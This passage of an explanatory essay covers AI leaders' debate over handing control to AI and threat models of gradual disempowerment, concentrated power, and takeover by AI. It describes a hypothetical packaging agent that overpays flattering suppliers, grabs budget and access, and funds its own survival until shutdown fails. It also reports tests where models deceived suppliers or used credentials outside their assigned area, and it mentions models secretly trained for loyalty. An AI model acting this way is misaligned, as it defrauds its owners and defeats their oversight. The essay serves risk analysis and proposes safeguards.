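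The report also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Supporters of giving AI agents more control often cite self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If AI drivers would cut that to 10,000, requiring human drivers would mean accepting 30,000 avoidable deaths a year. The argument is strong for driving because almost everyone wants fewer deaths and officials can count them. It is weaker for a national budget because voters can't use a similar count to decide whether to spend more on pensions or schools.

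Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

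According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Anthropic's CEO thinks more freedom for AI would be desirable in many cases and save many lives. But he would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision, and would accept slowing or stopping some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its original report.

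Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Before the dispute, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that people could lose control through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he wants people to have agency over the future. At a New York Times event in November, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the phrase Amodei later used. According to The Washington Times (2025), Altman had already warned in July 2025, before the dispute, of a future in which society has to rely on AI systems it can't really understand and drifts off course without anyone intending harm.

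Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's position in more detail on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also praises commercial competition for driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But competition may also push companies to delegate faster than they would like, so limits that bind every company would be easier to keep than one company's promise.

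Amodei accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with his criticism of the slogans. The criticism has some force, but it also applies to Anthropic, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are all building systems that do more work without people. Mills also reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they fear it will add to a public backlash. Commercial interest may therefore explain part of the new emphasis on human control.

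Dean Ball thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of companies and governments, whether or not they want it to. In a lecture at Harvard, he called this a "silent consensus" and urged the audience to reject it. He said the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). This belief could help bring about a handover, because a manager who thinks one is certain has less reason to resist the next small step.

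Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car or a cancer drug but hard to apply inside a government, because approving a benefit claim is both a task and an act of government. An agency could hand claims, inspections and permits over to AI agents one at a time, and each handover might look like ordinary automation to the official who approved it.

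## Could wider access cost people control of their institutions?

It could, but only through several steps, and there is no evidence that any country has gone through all of them. Researchers describe three ways this could happen. Institutions could come to rely so little on people that they stop serving them. A few people could gain power over everyone else by commanding large numbers of AI systems. Or an AI agent could use access that people gave it to build influence for a goal nobody intended.

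### Why institutions serve people

The argument for gradual disempowerment starts with why governments and markets do roughly what people want today. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that institutions need people to work for them, pay taxes and follow rules. This dependence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it.

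Suppose Ana, the saver from earlier sections, works in the accounts department of a food company. Her employer needs her work, so it pays her, and she can strike or leave. Shops stock what she likes because she has wages to spend. The government taxes those wages, so it gains if she is healthy and well educated. The chain that could break these ties looks like this:

1. AI systems take over most paid work, including Ana's, because they are cheaper or faster.
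2. Income and tax revenue then come mainly from AI systems and their owners.
3. Companies and governments lose much of their practical reason to serve people like Ana.
4. People's votes, protests and purchases become too weak to change this.

The source of a government's taxes affects people's bargaining power. In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. A strike that cut the year's wages by a tenth would cost the government about $8 billion. If AI companies later pay $90 billion of the $100 billion and workers pay the rest, the same strike would cost it only about $1 billion.

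Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Research has consistently found weaker democratic accountability in such states, according to Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is one. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions, partly because retirees vote.

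The claim that governments would neglect people they no longer need is therefore the most doubtful step in the argument. A country with strong elections might keep serving its citizens for a long time. Pensioners are an imperfect comparison, though, because the officials, soldiers and taxpayers around them are still human, and many have retired parents.

AI has also only begun to replace workers. Workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. In October 2025, Sharp and colleagues cited research that found little change in overall employment, but fewer junior hires in the industries most exposed to AI. But high wages early in automation wouldn't prove that workers were safe. In a simple economic model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

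### Culture without people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, by which they mean beliefs, habits, values and art. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. A belief that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed, which roughly limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting any person, and that limit would no longer hold.

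Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and companies trained later models on text that included those posts. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models take on the same character. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the case doesn't show that culture can function without people.

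### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose Ana loses her job and the government pays her $2,000 a month from a tax on AI companies. Her income is safe for now, but she has gone from paying taxes to relying on government payments. The government can threaten to cut her off, and she has little to withhold in return. Protecting her income now depends on keeping the government responsive to voters.

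Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If that brings them weaker rules, they can earn more and spend more.

In the past, people who lost power in one area could often push back from another. When a wealthy elite captured a government, for example, the threat of unrest sometimes restored a balance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that AI could weaken people's economic, political, military and ideological power at the same time, leaving them without another area from which to push back. But so far AI has advanced at very different speeds in different areas. It writes most of Anthropic's code, while governments use it mainly to prepare decisions. If that continues, people who lose bargaining power at work could still use their votes to protect themselves.

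### Losing influence and losing a livelihood

People could lose control and still become richer. Suppose they spend $90 of every $100 in an economy today. Years later, AI has expanded each $100 to $1,800, of which people spend $180. They can buy twice as much as before, but they direct only 10% of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

Now suppose that companies running AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until everything people need costs three times as much. People's $180 would then buy only what $60 buys today, leaving them a third poorer than at the start. If this went far enough, people would struggle to get food and housing in a booming economy, which is absolute disempowerment.

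Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative loss enormous, because people could no longer direct most of society's resources towards what they value. Some people might accept that loss if their income doubled. The absolute loss is easier to condemn, but more would have to go wrong for it to happen, since a government that still answered to voters could reserve land and energy for them.

### Too dependent to stop

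Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call erosion of control. In their account, people couldn't reverse it because they would have lost the practical ability to run their institutions without AI, whereas in gradual disempowerment the obstacle is that institutions lose their reasons to serve people.

A company might first let agents write its emails, then manage its suppliers, then supervise whole departments. This makes business faster and more complicated, so the company needs still more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, its staff forget how to do the work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to reliance on a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. Armed forces would have another reason to keep their AI systems, because an army that gave them up might lose to one that hadn't.

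People can depend on a system and still control it if enough of them understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. No modern country can do without electricity, for example, yet governments still set safety rules for the companies that supply it and can replace those that fail. Losing the skills to notice problems is therefore more dangerous than the dependence itself.

### A few people with millions of workers

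Large undertakings have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Those people can refuse to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because members of an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

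If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. A small group could gain control of the systems' instructions and give orders that many human officials would have refused. The group could then use the systems against the courts, rivals and voters who might otherwise remove it from power.

80,000 Hours describes several ways a group might get that control. A government could design military systems to obey its leader instead of the law. A developer could secretly train its models to favour the company, and those models could pass this loyalty on to later models they helped build. Someone could also hack many systems at once. As with Diella, Albania's AI minister, whoever could change the instructions would hold the real power.

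In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described a less visible way people could lose control of their institutions. In her scenario, elections continue, but political parties use biased AI systems from big technology companies to help choose their candidates. Most voters have no job, so the candidates compete over who will pay them more. A small group privately decides foreign policy and what to invest in, so elections no longer settle the most important questions.

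A group with only a few helpers probably could not control enough systems to take over. A forum post, *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, argues that a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer people who can refuse, but concedes that automated forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Each of these gives people a chance to refuse. Rival companies and governments would also have AI systems. 80,000 Hours points out that almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, would lose from such a takeover and so has a reason to resist it.

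Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its December 2025 level. AI has improved a great deal since then, but governments have not come close to replacing a civil service or an army with it.

### Better agents for those who can pay

Power could also shift towards richer people and companies without any takeover. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. Suppose Ana uses a free agent to dispute a home insurance claim, while the insurer runs thousands of more capable agents that have handled millions of disputes. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a more capable company agent consistently got better deals than a weaker agent acting for a consumer. If weaker bargaining cost Ana 2% of the $40,000 she spends each year, she would lose $800 a year, probably without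 noticing.

The same inequality could affect politics. A wealthy group could use many agents to flood a public consultation or run a long influence campaign, while a residents' association might have one agent and a few volunteers.

But cheap agents could also narrow existing gaps. Wealthy people already pay lawyers and accountants to deal with officials. An agent that filled in forms and claimed benefits for free would most help people who can't afford such advisers. Sharp and colleagues leave open which effect will be stronger. The answer depends partly on whether the best agents stay much better than the cheap ones, and on whether banks and software companies let every customer's agent connect to their services.

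### An agent with a goal nobody intended

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer or user didn't intend. Such a system might try to gain money or wider access even without any hostility towards people, because both are useful for many different goals. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this doesn't mean every capable AI system would seek power.

Suppose Ana's employer gives an agent $50,000 a month to buy packaging, and the agent's training has left it with an unnoticed aim of staying in use. The danger could grow as follows:

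1. The agent favours suppliers who praise it to the managers, and pays them slightly too much.
2. It uses its good reputation to ask for a larger budget and access to more accounts.
3. It spends some of the money on people or other agents who can help it keep running.
4. By the time the managers notice, closing its account no longer stops it.
5. It gains enough influence to affect a whole market or government.

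A spending limit might not catch the early steps, because each payment is within the budget. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that an agent may have technical access to more than it is authorised to use, and that it can influence the people who hold the powers it lacks. The company would have to check what the agent can do, as well as what its instructions allow.

Tests reported in 2026 showed parts of this chain. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, some models deceived suppliers through email they were allowed to use. In a deliberately weakened test environment, some of Anthropic's models used passwords or files from outside their assigned work area, though the newest did so much less often than an earlier one.

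Neither test shows an agent secretly building up power over months. The vending models used bad means, but they were pursuing the high bank balance that the researchers had asked for. Other agents, like some in the trading tests, break limits by mistake. There is much stronger evidence that agents sometimes do things their owners wouldn't allow than that they have lasting goals of their own.

The claim that agents could turn small gains into influence over an institution has the least support. Agents still struggle to run even a small business at a profit, and a misaligned agent would also have to get past banks, auditors and colleagues. Many agents could have a better chance than one. If agents at 1,000 companies each diverted $100 a month, they would take $1.2 million a year, possibly without any single company noticing. But the agents would need to share a goal and pool the money without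 leaving a trail. Future agents may be much better at this, so today's failures are reassuring only for now.

### What permanent loss would require

Even if every step in one of these chains happened, people might recover. Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, which examines how each step towards a disaster could happen and what might stop it, uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of society and have no realistic way of getting it back. People could be disempowered in this sense even if they were healthy and prosperous. Delegating a great deal to AI systems doesn't meet the test as long as people can still challenge decisions, change the systems' goals and replace the systems.

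A slow recovery doesn't prove that a loss of control is permanent. A government might let AI agents decide benefit claims and then fail for ten years to take the work back. Claimants could suffer badly, but the loss would be reversible if a new parliament could still pay for caseworkers and train them. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why every such remedy would remain unavailable.

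AI could make concentrated power harder to reverse. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did both the work and the fighting. A government run by AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death, as 80,000 Hours notes. Hadshar points out that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single world power would have no rivals. All of this would require AI systems that can run a state largely by themselves, which today's systems can't do.

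Sienicki and Sienicki also separate losses that follow a catastrophe from those that don't. The total chance of a permanent loss is:

(chance of a catastrophe × chance that people never recover from it) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

They give no estimates, but invented numbers show why the last part matters. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and people would fail to recover from it 20% of the time, the chance of permanent loss from a catastrophe is 2%. If gradual change has a 3% chance of ending in permanent loss, the total is 5%, and a government that prepared only for sudden disasters would ignore more than half the risk.

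### Reasons to expect people to keep control

Owners and voters still hold the legal power. Ana can disconnect her agent, shareholders can replace a company's directors, and a parliament can repeal a law that lets software decide claims. These powers are the best protection people have today because banks, courts and police enforce them.

But legal power helps only people who can use it. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people need enough information to see a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. Polish officials could overrule the software that sorted unemployed people but almost never did. Asking an AI system to explain its answer may not help much, because the explanation may not match how the system reached that answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to cross-examine a model as a lawyer would a witness.

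Ownership can also become a weaker source of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge about England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders in today's companies could likewise fall behind the owners of faster-growing AI businesses.

Institutions can also take work back from AI, as Klarna and the Polish government did. But an institution that had relied on agents for twenty years might have to train a new workforce before it could switch them off.

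Another reason for reassurance is that aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as regulators and professions learned from accidents. But corrections can come late, as the US ban on unchecked share orders and the end of Robodebt did. If agents gain important new abilities every few months and a new rule takes two years, regulators will often be late. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the delay needn't leave people unprotected, since an existing restriction may already cover the new behaviour. A $500 spending cap, for example, limits a more capable agent just as firmly, provided the agent can't get around it.

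Agents could also strengthen citizens. An agent that could explain a Robodebt demand, find old payslips and file an appeal would have helped many people who gave up and paid. Hadshar thinks AI tools might let ordinary people organise much faster than they can now. Agents are a good answer to worries about complicated laws and unequal access to advice if they work for their users. But a company that supplies millions of agents could tilt their advice in its own favour. And even a loyal agent couldn't replace the bargaining power Ana would lose if her employer no longer needed her work.

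### What could reduce the risk

Identifying agents clearly would help with all three threats but solve none of them. If each agent carried a verifiable record of whom it acted for, a bank could trace a suspicious payment and a regulator could see when one company was running a million agents. Governments could also measure how much is being delegated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. But these figures would miss agents that pose as people, and the records wouldn't show an agent's goals.

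The most direct protection against a misaligned agent is to give it narrow permissions that the owner can withdraw. If the packaging agent can pay only approved suppliers, can't raise its own budget and loses access every month unless a manager renews it, it has much less room to gain influence. The company also has to limit its agents as a group, because 500 agents with $1,000 each can spend $500,000. Permissions do little against concentrated power, because the people at the top set them, or against gradual disempowerment, because an agent can replace Ana without exceeding its permissions.

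Liability encourages owners to supervise their agents when a mistake has an identifiable victim and a loss that can be measured in money. A supplier cheated of $10,000, for example, can sue. But no court can order compensation for a small decline in voters' influence, and a company that replaces its staff with agents that work well may have done no harm that the law recognizes.

Addressing concentrated power requires other measures. 80,000 Hours suggests checking models for secret loyalties, training them to follow the law, protecting whistleblowers, and giving legislatures and auditors access to the best AI systems. But Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. Similarly, an AI system trained to refuse illegal orders could misjudge the law and block an elected government's legitimate orders.

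Keeping people who can resume the work is expensive, but it helps with every threat. It preserves skills and keeps some officials in place who could refuse an order. It also makes off switches much easier to use, including the kind of market-wide one that the Bank of England may explore, because an institution can switch off a faulty agent without stopping its services.

Suppose a benefits office once had 200 caseworkers who each decided ten claims a day, or 2,000 a day between them. Agents now do the work, but the office keeps 20 caseworkers. If it had to shut the agents down, these 20 could decide only 200 claims a day, and after 30 working days 54,000 claims would be waiting. But if one claim in ten was urgent, they could decide all the urgent ones on time. Employing them at $60,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, a tenth of the old wage bill.

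The caseworkers would need to decide real claims every week to keep their skills. A second set of AI agents would be a cheaper backup, but it might share the first set's faults. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a backup must be independent of the failure it is meant to cover. They also note that extra copies of a system can keep a service running but make a harmful process harder to stop.

A manager under pressure to save money would probably cut the 20 caseworkers first, because in most years the office wouldn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of most limits on AI, because the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A country that kept such limits might also fall behind one that didn't. They therefore regard limits mostly as stopgaps and want international agreement, as well as research into how people could keep their influence when institutions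 no longer need their work. They concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Stopgaps could still be worthwhile, because an institution that keeps its skilled staff for another ten years can reverse its decision to rely on AI during that time.
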